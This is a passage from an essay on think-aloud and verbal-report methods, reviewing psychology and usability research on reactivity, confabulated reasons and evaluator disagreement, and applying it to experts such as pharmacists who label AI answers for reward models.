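The ratings of students who had not analysed the jams correlated 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who had. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people looking for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and base their ratings on it.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* raises a good objection. Most of the students tasted all five jams before they wrote any reasons, so they may have been struggling to remember which was which. In an early version of the study, five people gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and they agreed more closely with the experts. That sample is too small to prove much, but if the delay caused the problem, commenting is less likely to distort an annotator's judgement when the answer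 is still on the screen.

Wilson and Schooler's second study is less famous but closer to what annotators do. They gave 243 students information about nine psychology courses and compared their preferences with the opinions of students who had taken the courses. One group wrote down their reasons for wanting or not wanting each course, another stopped at every piece of information to rate whether it made them more or less likely to enrol, and a control group just read the descriptions. Both kinds of reflection led to choices further from the experienced students' advice than the control group's. Rating every item did more harm than giving reasons, apparently because students who had rated everything found the courses harder to tell apart.

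This ought to concern anyone who designs evaluation forms, because a form that makes clinicians score a reply on seven criteria before giving an overall preference gives them much the same task as "rate every item". Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little?*, repeated the course experiment with some changes and found that students who reflected on their decision were worse than the control group at separating important from unimportant information. The students themselves admitted that they had not weighted the information as they should have.

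The kind of task may partly explain why this result differs from the meta-analysis, in which explaining helped. In McMackin and Slovic (2000), *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, reasoning explicitly made people's judgements worse on an "intuitive" task and better on an "analytic" one. Most of the pharmacist's work looks analytic. Judging whether a reply to a grieving patient sounds kind is probably more intuitive, like judging jam, and a single AI answer can call for both sorts of judgement.

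Expertise may also matter. According to AcaWiki's summary of Wilson and Schooler's work, analysing reasons did not change the decisions of people who knew more about their own attitudes. Experts, such as professional jam tasters, also have words for what they notice. A change in preference is not necessarily for the worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that one could call the new attitudes better informed, though they think people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone.

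The other famous case is verbal overshadowing, in which describing something makes it harder to recognise. In a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, people watched a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then described the robber, and the others named states and their capitals. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up.

Later researchers had trouble repeating this, and one critic suggested that the effect came from journals publishing only the successes. *Registered Replication Report* (2014) describes a large collective attempt to settle the matter. The first round mistakenly placed the description immediately after the video, 20 minutes before the line-up, and found an effect of 4 points across 31 replications. In *Turning the Lens*, Schooler (2014) recounts that he had checked the plan and missed the error. A second round,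 with the description just before the line-up as in the original experiment, found an effect of 16 points. So the effect is real, but it is smaller than first reported and sensitive to timing.

In the replications, people who described the robber were more likely to say that he wasn't in the line-up, but not more likely to pick an innocent person. Describing him may have damaged their memory, or committing to a description may have made them choosier about what would match it. The second would be a change in severity, and an expert who has just spelled out what a good answer must contain might become choosier in the same way.

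None of these people were thinking aloud. The jam tasters wrote lists after they had finished tasting. The students choosing courses had to give reasons or ratings. The witnesses spent five minutes describing a face from memory, feature by feature, in as much detail as possible. All of these tasks are Level 3 in Ericsson and Simon's scheme. The experiments are a reason to be wary of comment boxes and long scoring forms, but they give little evidence against asking experts to "keep talking", except when an expert starts defending her thoughts instead of just voicing them.

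### When the transcript describes a better judge

Explaining can improve people's judgement, which becomes a problem when a developer takes explanations from one set of sessions and labels from another.

Suppose pharmacists working in silence catch 60 of every 100 unsafe answers, and pharmacists who explain each choice catch 75 (both figures are invented). A developer trains a reward model on the silent pharmacists' labels, but reads the other group's explanations to learn how such judgements are made. The explanations describe thorough checks for drug interactions and kidney function, so the developer assumes the labels were based on the same checks. The reward model will learn from the 40 in every 100 unsafe answers that the silent pharmacists missed, and the transcripts won't show those misses.

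How much this matters depends on what the transcripts are for. Better judgement helps a developer who wants to write a rubric, since the aim is a list of things worth checking. But transcripts from people who judge better when they explain themselves will mislead a developer who wants to know why existing labels look the way they do. They are also dangerous for finding out where overseers get fooled, because they hide the mistakes the developer is looking for, such as the 15 answers that only the explainers caught. If Anthropic's vendor had made its testers justify every approval aloud, more than 13.6% of them would probably have caught the dangerous command, and the recordings would have shown people who read the prompts.

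One remedy is to collect the labels in the same sessions where the experts think aloud. This takes longer, perhaps two to three times as long, based on Baranowski's clinical psychologists. On matters of taste, the explained labels may also be no better than unexplained ones.

### Measuring it

Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers could not yet use theory to predict which tasks are unaffected by thinking aloud, and that they should check by adding a comparison group that works silently. Khaled Barkaoui has done this with essay markers, and usability researchers have done it with website users.

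A developer might recruit 40 pharmacists, give them the same 30 pairs of answers, and ask 20 of the pharmacists, chosen at random, to think aloud. The developer plants an error, such as a wrong dose, in ten of the pairs so that those pairs have a right choice. Comparing the groups shows whether those who thought aloud took longer, caught more of the planted errors, or scored the other answers more harshly.

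Strategy is harder to compare, because people who work silently leave no transcript. The developer can measure part of it by varying a feature of the answers. Suppose that putting the same advice in a table raises the share of pharmacists who choose it from 50% to 65% when they work silently, but only from 50% to 55% when they think aloud. Talking has then reduced the table's effect from 15 percentage points to 5. If nobody in the transcripts seems to care about tables, that would be a fairly accurate description of the pharmacists who talked, but it would mislead the developer about those who produce the labels in silence.

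By a standard calculation, a design like this needs about 290 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%. Twenty pharmacists who each review ten planted errors produce only 200 judgements, and these are not independent, because one pharmacist's carelessness affects all ten of their judgements. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a study is therefore weak evidence that talking is harmless.

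Having every pharmacist judge some pairs aloud and some in silence would help, because each person then serves as her own comparison. Russo and colleagues had their students switch between conditions for this reason. They also saw the risk that habits from the talking sessions carry over into the silent ones.

The silent group should differ from the talkers only in being silent, which takes some care to arrange. In *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, Ali and Peebles (2013) asked 60 students to interpret six line graphs each. Silent students studied a graph before telling the experimenter what it showed, so they had a chance to compose their account, which the talkers did not. Ali and Peebles therefore added a group who thought aloud and then summarised. They also had a group think aloud alone in the room, in case the experimenter's presence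 was the real distraction. The silent students interpreted more graphs correctly, and both extra groups did about as badly as the ordinary talkers. Ali and Peebles call this a definitive demonstration, which is a strong claim for 15 people per group, but the extra groups are worth copying. The result is also a concern for think-aloud studies of AI outputs, because the graphs stayed in view throughout, much as an AI answer does.

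Other questions on the annotation form, such as how confident the annotator is, can also cause reactivity, so both groups need the same questions. In one experiment that Double and Birney review, rating their confidence after each Raven's problem raised the scores of people who already believed in their own reasoning and lowered the scores of people who didn't.

Finally, the silent group has to resemble the people whose labels the developer uses. In a footnote, Russo and colleagues suggest that someone thinking aloud may be about as motivated as a person with a real problem to solve, and that the silent student in a laboratory may be the unnatural one. A pharmacist who answers for real patients is careful without being recorded, but an annotator working alone at home for a fee per item may not be. If the silent group sits in a laboratory with a researcher behind them, both groups may be more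 careful than usual, and the comparison will show no reactivity even though the annotators at home judge quite differently.

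## Whether the report is complete and true

Even if speaking has no effect on the pharmacist's judgement, her transcript could still be a poor account of how she reached it. Psychologists use the word veridicality for how faithfully a report reflects the thinking it describes, and a report can fall short in two ways. The pharmacist may leave something out, such as that the neat table briefly made answer A look trustworthy. Omissions like this make the report less complete. Her report may also contain an invention, meaning something that never happened, such as comparing both answers with the drug's official labelling.

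Inventions are worse for an analyst than omissions. A developer who expects omissions can record more pharmacists, but an invention looks like any other line in the transcript. The analyst lists "checks the official labelling" as a criterion and perhaps counts 12 of 20 pharmacists as using it. More recordings may not correct the mistake. If people draw their explanations from shared ideas about what causes what, as Nisbett and Wilson thought, many pharmacists will invent the same thing. Someone writing a rubric might not mind, since checking the labelling is a good idea whether or not anybody did it, but the mistake would mislead a developer who wants to know why the pharmacists missed unsafe answers.

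Veridicality is also harder to test than reactivity, because there is no perfect record of a person's thinking to compare the report with. Researchers can get around this by setting up a situation in which some reports must be false, whatever the person was thinking.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to secretly hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including those who reported a suspicion later, they detected no more than 26% of the swaps, and they did no better when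 the two faces looked very different. This was the first experiment on choice blindness.

People who missed the swap explained a choice they had not made. They must have invented some of their reasons, as when someone said they had chosen a woman for her dark hair, though the woman they had chosen was blonde. Other reasons must have come from the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had picked her because she smiled. Many remarks were too general to link to either face.

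Independent raters found that explanations of swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones, so an analyst can't treat a confident, detailed report as more likely to be true. Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical" reading of this, on which people usually invent their reasons for real choices too. The similarity doesn't show that, because people who remember a reason and people who make one up could easily sound alike.

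Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the trick but were too polite to mention it. In another study, with faces and abstract patterns, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often later remembered the swapped-in picture as the one they had chosen. If a researcher waits before asking for reasons, the explanation may therefore be based on a false memory of the choice itself.

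### The same trick with AI answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the experiment to the kind of annotation that AI developers use. Fifty crowd workers each read 20 short conversations and picked the better of two AI replies. After half of these choices, a new page displayed the chosen reply and asked for a written justification. Four of those pages instead showed the rejected reply, under a heading that said the worker had selected it. The workers objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected.

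In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The worker chose a reply that explained the connection with Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

The workers' justifications were more mixed than the 91% might suggest, and that figure is not the share of their reasons that were invented. Language models sorted the justifications by which reply they described, and people checked the results.

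| What the worker wrote | Trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons that fit the swapped reply | 42 (21%) | Praise for a clear list of steps, which only the swapped reply had |
| Reasons that fit the original choice | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the original reply had |
| Generic praise | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |
| An objection to the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |

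Only the 42 justifications in the first row are clear inventions. The workers in the second row seem to have written from memory without looking closely at the page. What they remembered was real, but it may not have decided their choice. The generic remarks would fit almost any reply, so they don't help in writing a rubric, even if they are true. The 21% result shows that people can write a plausible justification from whatever is in front of them, but it doesn't estimate how often annotators invent reasons in ordinary work, where nobody swaps the replies.

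Some workers also knew more than they reported during the task. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the worker wrote that this was not the reply they had selected, so a worker who merely called the swapped reply poor counted as having missed it. Nine workers who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that unreported detection makes no difference to a developer, who receives the same data either way. It does matter when studying whether people know their own reasons, because a paid worker may notice a swap and simply not want to dispute it.

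In a separate experiment, Wu swapped some preference labels at random before training two reward models. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies in the smaller model, while the larger model took about 33%. With 30% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on the usual test fell by only 4.5 percentage points, so bad labels could go unnoticed. The experiment with crowd workers doesn't show that their labels were bad, however, because the swap in that experiment came after they had chosen.

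These findings are stronger evidence against comment boxes than against thinking aloud. The workers wrote their reasons after choosing, with only one reply on the screen. If Wu had recorded them talking while they compared the two replies, the recording would have ended before the swap, so their reasons would have been about the replies they were actually comparing. Those reasons might still not be true, because someone who has already settled on a reply may start justifying it before she clicks.

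The workers were also judging unfamiliar text on subjects they may not have cared about. A pharmacist who has just rejected an answer because it could destroy a patient's muscles would probably notice if a form listed it as her choice. Wu cites research on moral opinions in which people immediately noticed a third to a half of the reversals, compared with 13% for faces. This suggests firmer views give some protection, though people still missed at least half at first. Experts also don't have firm views about everything they judge, so the pharmacist might easily miss a swap between two correct answers that differ only in style.

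### Remembering the choice before explaining it

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, 2013) thought that participants in the face experiment had never really tried to remember their choice. Someone asked to explain a choice while holding the photograph can just comment on the photograph. So the researchers repeated the experiment with 30 students and changed how they asked about one of the three swapped choices.

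For that choice, the photograph stayed face down while an interviewer questioned the student for 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer asked the student to think back to when the two faces appeared, then asked what they had looked at first and what happened next. The interviewer never asked "why" and avoided suggesting anything about the faces. The student turned the photograph over only after the interview.

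Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after these interviews, compared with 16 of 48 (33%) when the experimenter simply asked for their reasons. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with skilled help.

The totals include students who spoke up only when the researchers asked about the experiment at the end or revealed the trick. Students noticed 8 of the 25 swaps immediately after a guided interview and 5 of the 48 without one, so the interviews still made a large difference. But the interviewer knew which photographs were swapped and could have unintentionally revealed this. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that a separate interviewer would have been pointless because the interviewer's job was to help students remember. I would have been more convinced if they had used one.

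A more serious problem is that the detections don't show that students knew why they chose a face. A student who has spent half an hour recalling one face should be good at recognising that another is different. Petitmengin and colleagues infer from the students' memory of the faces that their descriptions of choosing were reliable too, but someone could remember a woman's earrings perfectly and still be wrong about whether they affected the choice.

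One student, Rodolphe, chose between two faces in two seconds. In an interview of seventeen and a half minutes, he recalled noticing the woman's eyes, her jaw and the contrast between her hair and skin, and wondering whether the light on her face came from the sun or a lamp. All of this may have gone through his mind in two seconds. But when the interviewer asked whether he had looked at the hair and forehead together or one after the other, he was silent for five seconds and then said "at the same time". He may have remembered this, or he may have picked one of the two answers on offer. The guided accounts averaged 2,900 words and the ordinary ones 208, and the extra words could include invented details as well as remembered ones.

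The experiment still suggests a simple way to improve interviews about AI outputs. A researcher who wants a retrospective report can hide both answers and ask the pharmacist what she remembers reading, and in what order, before showing them to her again. Hiding the answers also keeps her from judging them a second time. The method may work less well for judgements of tone. After guided interviews, the students who still missed the swap had all chosen by the feeling a face gave them, whereas most of those who noticed it had compared particular features.

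### How much experts leave out

An expert's report may be true and still leave out a lot, because practised skills become automatic. People who train surgeons run into this problem when they try to write down what an expert does. One response is cognitive task analysis, a group of methods in which an interviewer takes experts through real cases and asks structured questions about the decisions behind each step.

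Advocates of these methods often say that experts leave out about 70% of their decisions. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, a course description by Yates, Feldon and Clark, states this as a general fact about experts describing complex tasks. An omission rate that high would alarm anyone building a rubric from what pharmacists say, but three studies of surgical procedures that found similar rates are small and hard to interpret.

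*Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) is the study closest to thinking aloud. Three surgeons performed a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, while a junior doctor watched. The researchers told the surgeons to "think out loud" and to describe their steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. An interviewer later used the videos to question each surgeon, and the researchers drew up a checklist of steps and decisions from the answers. During the procedure, the surgeons had voiced 43%, 25% and 38% of the decisions on the checklist, so they left out about 65% on average.

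*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) is a more direct source for the 70%. Nine surgeons described how to insert an emergency shunt, a tube that restores blood flow through a damaged artery. Four described it from memory alone, and five had instruments and visual aids. The researchers compared these descriptions with an interview of a tenth surgeon, which an eleventh had approved. The surgeons without aids omitted nearly 70% of the decision steps. They weren't doing the procedure as they described it, so this is evidence about descriptions from memory rather than thinking aloud.

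In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts taught an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck. They left out 73% of the decision steps, though the researchers' list had only five, and 51% of the 27 action steps. When an interviewer asked them to describe the procedure, they mentioned 44% of all the steps without prompting and 66% with it.

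The studies agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because some of the same researchers worked on the first two and all three concern surgical procedures. The larger problem is that they count any checklist item a surgeon doesn't mention as an omission. The colonoscopy checklist includes choosing between two kinds of wire loop for removing growths, and deciding whether the patient has a cancer that nearly blocks the bowel. A surgeon might not mention the loop because his patient has no growths, and might not mention cancer because he never considered it. His report is incomplete only if he considered something without saying so, but his score falls in every case. Sullivan and colleagues also had only one analyst, acknowledge that no agreed standard existed, and give the number of decisions on the checklist as 14 in one place and 16 in another.

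Automation isn't the only possible explanation for what the surgeons left unsaid. Later questions about the video brought out some of the missing decisions, even though Sullivan and colleagues write that experts have "literally lost access" to their decisions. The surgeons either still had access to some of them or worked them out again while answering. In the second case, the interview added reasonable steps that the surgeons may not have gone through during the operation, and the more complete account would be partly invented. No one checked which of these happened.

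These studies are weak evidence about how much of an expert's own thinking goes unreported, and weaker still for experts who are reading text. But they give good reason to think that one expert's account will leave out much of what a group of experts would consider important. A developer who writes a rubric from one pharmacist's transcript should expect large gaps. Adding more pharmacists or asking follow-up questions would fill some of them, but that takes time. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis of a single procedure took about 30 hours.

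### Checking a report against something else

Although no perfect record of the pharmacist's thinking exists, her thinking leaves some traces that a researcher can compare with what she says.

An eye tracker can record where the pharmacist looks. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest using this to test claims such as having looked at the left-hand face first. If the pharmacist says that she compared the doses in both answers, but her gaze never reached the dose in B, the claim is probably false. If her gaze did reach it, she could have compared the doses, but the recording can't confirm that she did, because people can look at a number without thinking about it. If she looks at the table for a long time without commenting on it, she may have left something out of her report. The researcher can ask about it afterwards, though the pharmacist will then know that the table is of interest.

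Action logs take less work to collect, since the annotation software can record which references the expert opens, what she searches for and how long each answer stays on the screen. If she says "I looked up that trial" but never opened or searched for it, her claim is false, assuming she had no other screen or book. "That's not what the trial found" is harder to refute, because she may already know the trial. The log is therefore best for testing claims about what she did, and a researcher should be careful not to assume that she doesn't know something just because she didn't look it up.

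The researcher can also show the pharmacist the same pair of answers a few weeks later, in the opposite order. Suppose she chooses B both times, but says the first time that A was unsafe and the second time that B was shorter. Either she judged the pair differently the second time, or at least one report left something out. Giving the same reason twice is only modest evidence that it was her real reason, because a pharmacist who fills gaps with textbook rules will probably use the same rule each time.

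The researcher can also compare the transcript with a cued retrospective report, in which the expert watches a replay of her screen or gaze and says what she remembers thinking. The replay is best played without sound at first, because hearing her own voice would prompt her answers. If the two reports contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If the later report contains something new, she may have remembered a thought she had no time to voice, or she may be judging the AI's answers again. The researcher can look for support for the addition in the gaze recording or the log.

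Suppose the pharmacist never mentioned the table while thinking aloud, but the eye tracker shows she looked at it for six seconds. During the silent replay, she says she was looking for a warning to stop the simvastatin. Her account fits the gaze recording, and it would fit even better if her eyes had moved along the row on muscle damage. The neat layout may still have made her trust answer A a little more while she searched.

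All these checks work best on reports of what the expert looked at or did. If she mutters that answer A sounds too confident, no eye tracker or log can confirm that she thought so. The best evidence is that she said it while reading, before anyone asked her for a reason.

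## What usability testing has learned about the method

Usability testers record people thinking aloud to list the places where users have trouble with a product, so that designers can fix them. An AI developer who records experts would similarly use the transcripts to list the criteria experts apply and the errors they miss. Usability researchers have argued for decades about how complete and reliable such lists are. None of their experiments involved judging AI outputs, and most participants were students looking for things on websites.

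In a typical session, a tester gives someone a few tasks and records the screen and the person's voice. An analyst then reviews the recording and notes where the person strayed from the best route or sounded puzzled or annoyed. *Retrospective vs. concurrent think-aloud protocols* (Van den Haak, de Jong and Schellens, 2003) tested a university library's online catalogue this way. One task was to count the Dutch publications on Shakespeare. Some students couldn't find the advanced search button, and some didn't know what "truncation" meant, so the study listed both as problems.

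Testers often ignore Ericsson and Simon's rule that the researcher should say only "keep talking", because they want to ask why someone got stuck. Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, gives examples such as "could you tell us why you pressed the enter key?", which calls for Level 3 speech. Even testers who mean to follow the rule find it difficult. According to van den Haak and colleagues, Wright and Monk tried to compare strict sessions with looser ones in 1991, but the comparison failed because no tester in the strict group kept to the rules.

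Participants also break the rules. In four studies reviewed by Hertzum that were meant to be strict, explanations and descriptions of problems made up 14% to 34% of what people said while working. Some of this may have been muttering about a bad page, which the rules allow. But people in a usability test know that the tester wants to hear about the product, just as experts hired to evaluate AI answers know that the developer wants to hear about the answers. Developers should therefore expect some explaining even from correctly instructed experts.

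### Talking during the task or afterwards

Van den Haak and colleagues had 20 students think aloud while using the catalogue. Another 20 worked in silence and then commented on a video of what they had done. The two groups revealed almost the same number of problems per person, but in different ways.

| How the problem came to light | Talking during the task | Talking over the video |
|---|---|---|
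| Behaviour only | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Speech only | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Both | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Total | 13.9 | 13.6 |

Speech during the task revealed very little that the analysts could not have seen on the screen, only one problem for every two people who thought aloud. The students who talked while working also completed fewer of the seven tasks (2.6 on average, against 3.3) and had more visible trouble. Van den Haak and colleagues concluded that talking had caused some of the difficulties, so a few of the problems on the list may not affect people who use the catalogue in silence.

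Alhadreti and Mayhew (2018), in *Rethinking Thinking Aloud*, found nearly the opposite. They tested another university library's website with 60 students. Twenty talked during the tasks, 20 talked over a video afterwards, and 20 did both. Talking during the tasks revealed 9.6 problems per person, and talking afterwards revealed only 6.4. Speech alone accounted for 2.7 problems in the first group and 1.0 in the second. The groups did about equally well on the tasks. Alhadreti and Mayhew suggest that the students who worked in silence had forgotten some of their difficulties by the time they saw the video.

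Having students think aloud both during the tasks and again afterwards added little. These students revealed 52 different problems, but only five came from the second round alone, and all five were minor. The evaluator spent 1,373 minutes running and analysing the sessions in which students talked only during the tasks, 2,245 minutes on those in which they talked only afterwards, and 2,383 minutes on those in which they did both.

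Hertzum combined 14 comparisons of talking during the task and talking afterwards, with 416 users, and found almost no average difference in the number of problems per person. The true average could still moderately favour either method. Individual results ranged from a very large advantage for talking during the task to a large one for talking afterwards, and whether a study followed the strict rules explained only a modest part of this variation. So a developer can't tell from this research which method would reveal more about pharmacists.

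People who talk afterwards probably explain more and suggest more improvements, which might help in writing a rubric. In the usability tests, though, the extra explanations did not help identify more problems overall. The reports can at least be accurate about where people looked. Hertzum cites an experiment by Guan and colleagues in which 88% of the screen elements that people mentioned afterwards matched the eye-tracking record, and only 3% were things they had never looked at. But remembering what one looked at is easier than knowing why one preferred it, so this result doesn't answer Nisbett and Wilson's objection.

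### What happens when the tester asks questions

Some experiments have compared strict thinking aloud with more relaxed versions. *Scrutinising usability evaluation* (Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen, 2009) found that strict thinking aloud slowed people down but otherwise had little or no effect on their behaviour. The meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues later found much the same across many kinds of task. In the 2009 study, people in relaxed sessions also took longer, moved around the websites more and found the work more mentally demanding.

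*Think-aloud protocols* (Olmsted-Hawala, Murphy and colleagues, 2010) compared three versions of the method with a silent control group in a double-blind study of an information-rich website. One version was traditional, one let the tester respond as a listener would, and one had the tester coach participants with questions and prompts. It reported that coached participants completed more tasks correctly and were more satisfied with the site. A designer who relied on the coached sessions would think the site was easier to use than it is. Likewise, a developer who questions pharmacists while they judge AI answers may overestimate how well pharmacists catch errors.

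Strict thinking aloud can also have odd effects. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, had 32 people play a code-breaking game like Mastermind and, in most rounds, interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds with a small matching task. The half who thought aloud solved about as many codes overall as the others and took slightly longer to deal with each interruption (3.7 seconds against 3.4). But when the only sign of an interruption was a white square on the screen, those thinking aloud solved 63% of the codes, compared with 39% for the others. None of the explanations Hertzum and Holmegaard considered fits all their results, and the white-square result could be a fluke, since each group had 16 people and the study made so many comparisons. Time pressure did not change the effect of thinking aloud.

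The experiment matters mainly to anyone who wants to record experts at work instead of in a quiet room, because most laboratory evidence that thinking aloud is harmless comes from people doing one thing at a time. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite a study of emergency departments in which physicians were interrupted an average of 16 times an hour and the nurses who coordinated shifts 25 times.

### Analysts who watch the same session

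The comparisons so far have mostly been between people who talked at different times or under different rules. MeasuringU, a usability consultancy, compared recordings of people thinking aloud with recordings of people who never spoke. Sauro, Atkins and Lewis report in *Does Thinking Aloud Reduce the Evaluator Effect?* that, in a set of 153 videos, evaluators found 36% to 50% more problems when people thought aloud. The firm has a commercial interest in usability testing, though it could presumably sell silent tests too. A bigger uncertainty is whether talking only revealed the extra problems or also caused some of them, as van den Haak and colleagues suspected it had in their own experiment.

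The figure also depends on who analyses the recordings, because analysts who study the same recordings with the same method list different problems. Usability researchers call this the evaluator effect. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators separately analyse videos of the same four sessions. Together they listed 93 problems, of which only 20% were on all four lists and 46% were on just one.

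Agreement between evaluators is usually measured by any-two agreement, which is the number of problems on both of two evaluators' lists divided by the number on at least one. In one of MeasuringU's comparisons, one evaluator listed 10 problems, another listed 16, and 8 were on both lists. Together they listed 18 different problems, so their agreement was 8/18, or 44%. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003), in *The evaluator effect*, reviewed eleven studies of thinking aloud and two other methods and found average agreements from 5% to 65%. Both beginners and experienced evaluators disagreed, and they did so about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

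Sauro and colleagues found that evaluators did not agree significantly more about usability problems when participants thought aloud. Four evaluators watched recordings of people trying to book a flight on an airline's website. Their agreement averaged 41% for the 16 videos with thinking aloud and 34% for the 24 silent ones. In one video, a participant realised aloud that he had been choosing a seat for a different flight than he thought, but only two of the four evaluators counted this as a problem. One of the four also decided which descriptions referred to the same problem, and someone else might have matched them differently and got different percentages.

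Clearer instructions for analysts may help more than speech from participants. Hertzum and Jacobsen blame the evaluator effect on vague goals, procedures and criteria for what counts as a problem. Alhadreti and Mayhew took steps to make their analysis more consistent, and an independent evaluator who checked six of their videos agreed with the original analysis 67% of the time on average. That is higher than in any of the studies Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed, although the websites and participants were different.

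The same thing could easily happen with the pharmacist's transcript. One analyst might record "nice table" as the criterion "clear formatting", while another ignores it because the pharmacist rejected that answer anyway. They need to agree beforehand whether to count passing remarks or only those the expert connects to her verdict. They should then work separately and compare lists, because an analyst who sees a colleague's list first will probably find the same things. Giving all the transcripts to one language model, as Wurgaft and colleagues did with their arithmetic game, avoids visible disagreement, but the model could omit the same criteria every time.

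### How many sessions are enough

Usability researchers also have a formula for how many people to record. Suppose that each session has a probability p of revealing a certain problem. One session misses it with probability 1 − p, and n sessions all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one session reveals it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the probability that one session reveals a given problem, is 0.31, five sessions reveal that problem with a probability of 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. If every problem has the same p, five sessions should also reveal about 84% of all problems on average. With a p of 0.10, five sessions reveal only 41%, and it takes about 18 to reach 85%. Van den Haak and colleagues mention two studies suggesting that five or six participants may be enough for fairly stable results, and a third that was much less optimistic. A difference in p could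 explain this kind of disagreement.

Problems don't all have the same p. In the library catalogue experiment, some problems affected almost all of the 40 students, but more than half affected five or fewer. Using an average p therefore makes the formula overestimate the share of problems found. Suppose half the problems have a p of 0.52 and the other half a p of 0.10, so that the average is again 0.31. Five sessions will reveal 97% of the common problems but only 41% of the rare ones, or 69% overall, instead of the 84% calculated from the average. The average itself also tends to be too high, because researchers calculate it only from the problems they found, and the ones they missed would have lowered it.

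The same arithmetic applies to criteria that experts mention. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, one expert in ten set out to check whether the AI system's citations were correct. If that is typical, a developer who records five experts has a 41% chance of including at least one who does this. The estimate is very rough because it comes from so few people, but it suggests that five transcripts could easily omit a check that belongs in every rubric.

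The analyst can also miss criteria that experts mention. If each expert has a 31% chance of mentioning a criterion and the analyst notices half of such mentions, each session has about a 15.5% chance of revealing it, and five sessions together have only a 57% chance. This assumes that the analyst's lapses are random. If she doesn't regard tone as a criterion, she will leave it out however many experts mention it.

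The formula also assumes that the sessions are independent, but sessions with experts who trained together are not. In an extreme case, all the pharmacists at a hospital would have the same habits, so that all of them check kidney function at 31% of hospitals and none do at the rest. Recording five pharmacists from one hospital would then give a 31% chance of hearing about kidney function, the same as recording one. Recording one pharmacist from each of five hospitals would raise the chance to 84%. If the whole profession overlooks something, p is zero, and no number of pharmacists will reveal it. The developer would need someone from another field, or a list of known errors to test the pharmacists with.

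### Applying this to AI outputs

Some of the practical advice from usability testing also applies to recording experts. Developers should have more than one analyst and choose experts who differ from one another. They can also act on a single remark, as designers do. If one student can't find the search button, a designer may decide to move it without knowing how many others would have the same trouble. Similarly, developers could add the pharmacist's idea of changing the antibiotic to a rubric after one mention, once other pharmacists have confirmed that it is sensible. But they can't determine from a handful of transcripts how many points to give it.

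The finding that speech adds little probably doesn't carry over to experts judging AI outputs. In the catalogue experiment, 93% of the comments students made while working corresponded to a difficulty the analysts could also see. Someone who is lost on a website clicks on the wrong things and goes back. A pharmacist comparing two answers mostly sits and reads, so almost everything the analyst learns about her reasons will come from what she says. Her comments are therefore more valuable than a website user's, but also harder to check.

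Participants in a usability test also have an authority that experts judging AI outputs lack. If a student finds a menu confusing, it is confusing, at least for that student, but an AI answer that convinces a pharmacist may still be wrong. A website's designer can therefore take it as a good sign when someone moves through a task smoothly and without complaint. A developer studying oversight can't, because the recording would look the same whether the expert had correctly approved a sound answer or been completely fooled by a bad one.

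Usability analysts know the best way to complete each task, so they can recognise when a user takes a wrong step. A developer can recognise a wrongly accepted answer only by knowing the right one in advance, which is another reason to plant errors. A pharmacist who accepts an invented reference will click the same button as one who accepts a real reference, and may say just as little.

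## What thinking aloud has shown about essay markers and annotators

A pharmacist judging an AI answer is doing something closer to marking an essay than to finding information on a library website. Both the pharmacist and the essay marker read open-ended text that can be good or bad in many ways, consult a written scale, and reduce what they noticed to a few numbers. Essay scores can decide who gets a university place or a visa, so language testers have long wanted to know how markers arrive at them. *The Application of Verbal Protocol Analysis in Second/Foreign Language Testing Research* (Sapsirin, 2016) traces language testers' use of verbal reports back to the 1980s.

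Most of this research concerns essays by people learning English, whose weak essays are usually easy to recognize, whereas an AI answer can be fluent and wrong. Essay markers also seldom have to check facts. Recordings of markers thinking aloud are therefore a better guide to how experts use a rubric than to which errors experts catch.

### What markers attend to without a rubric

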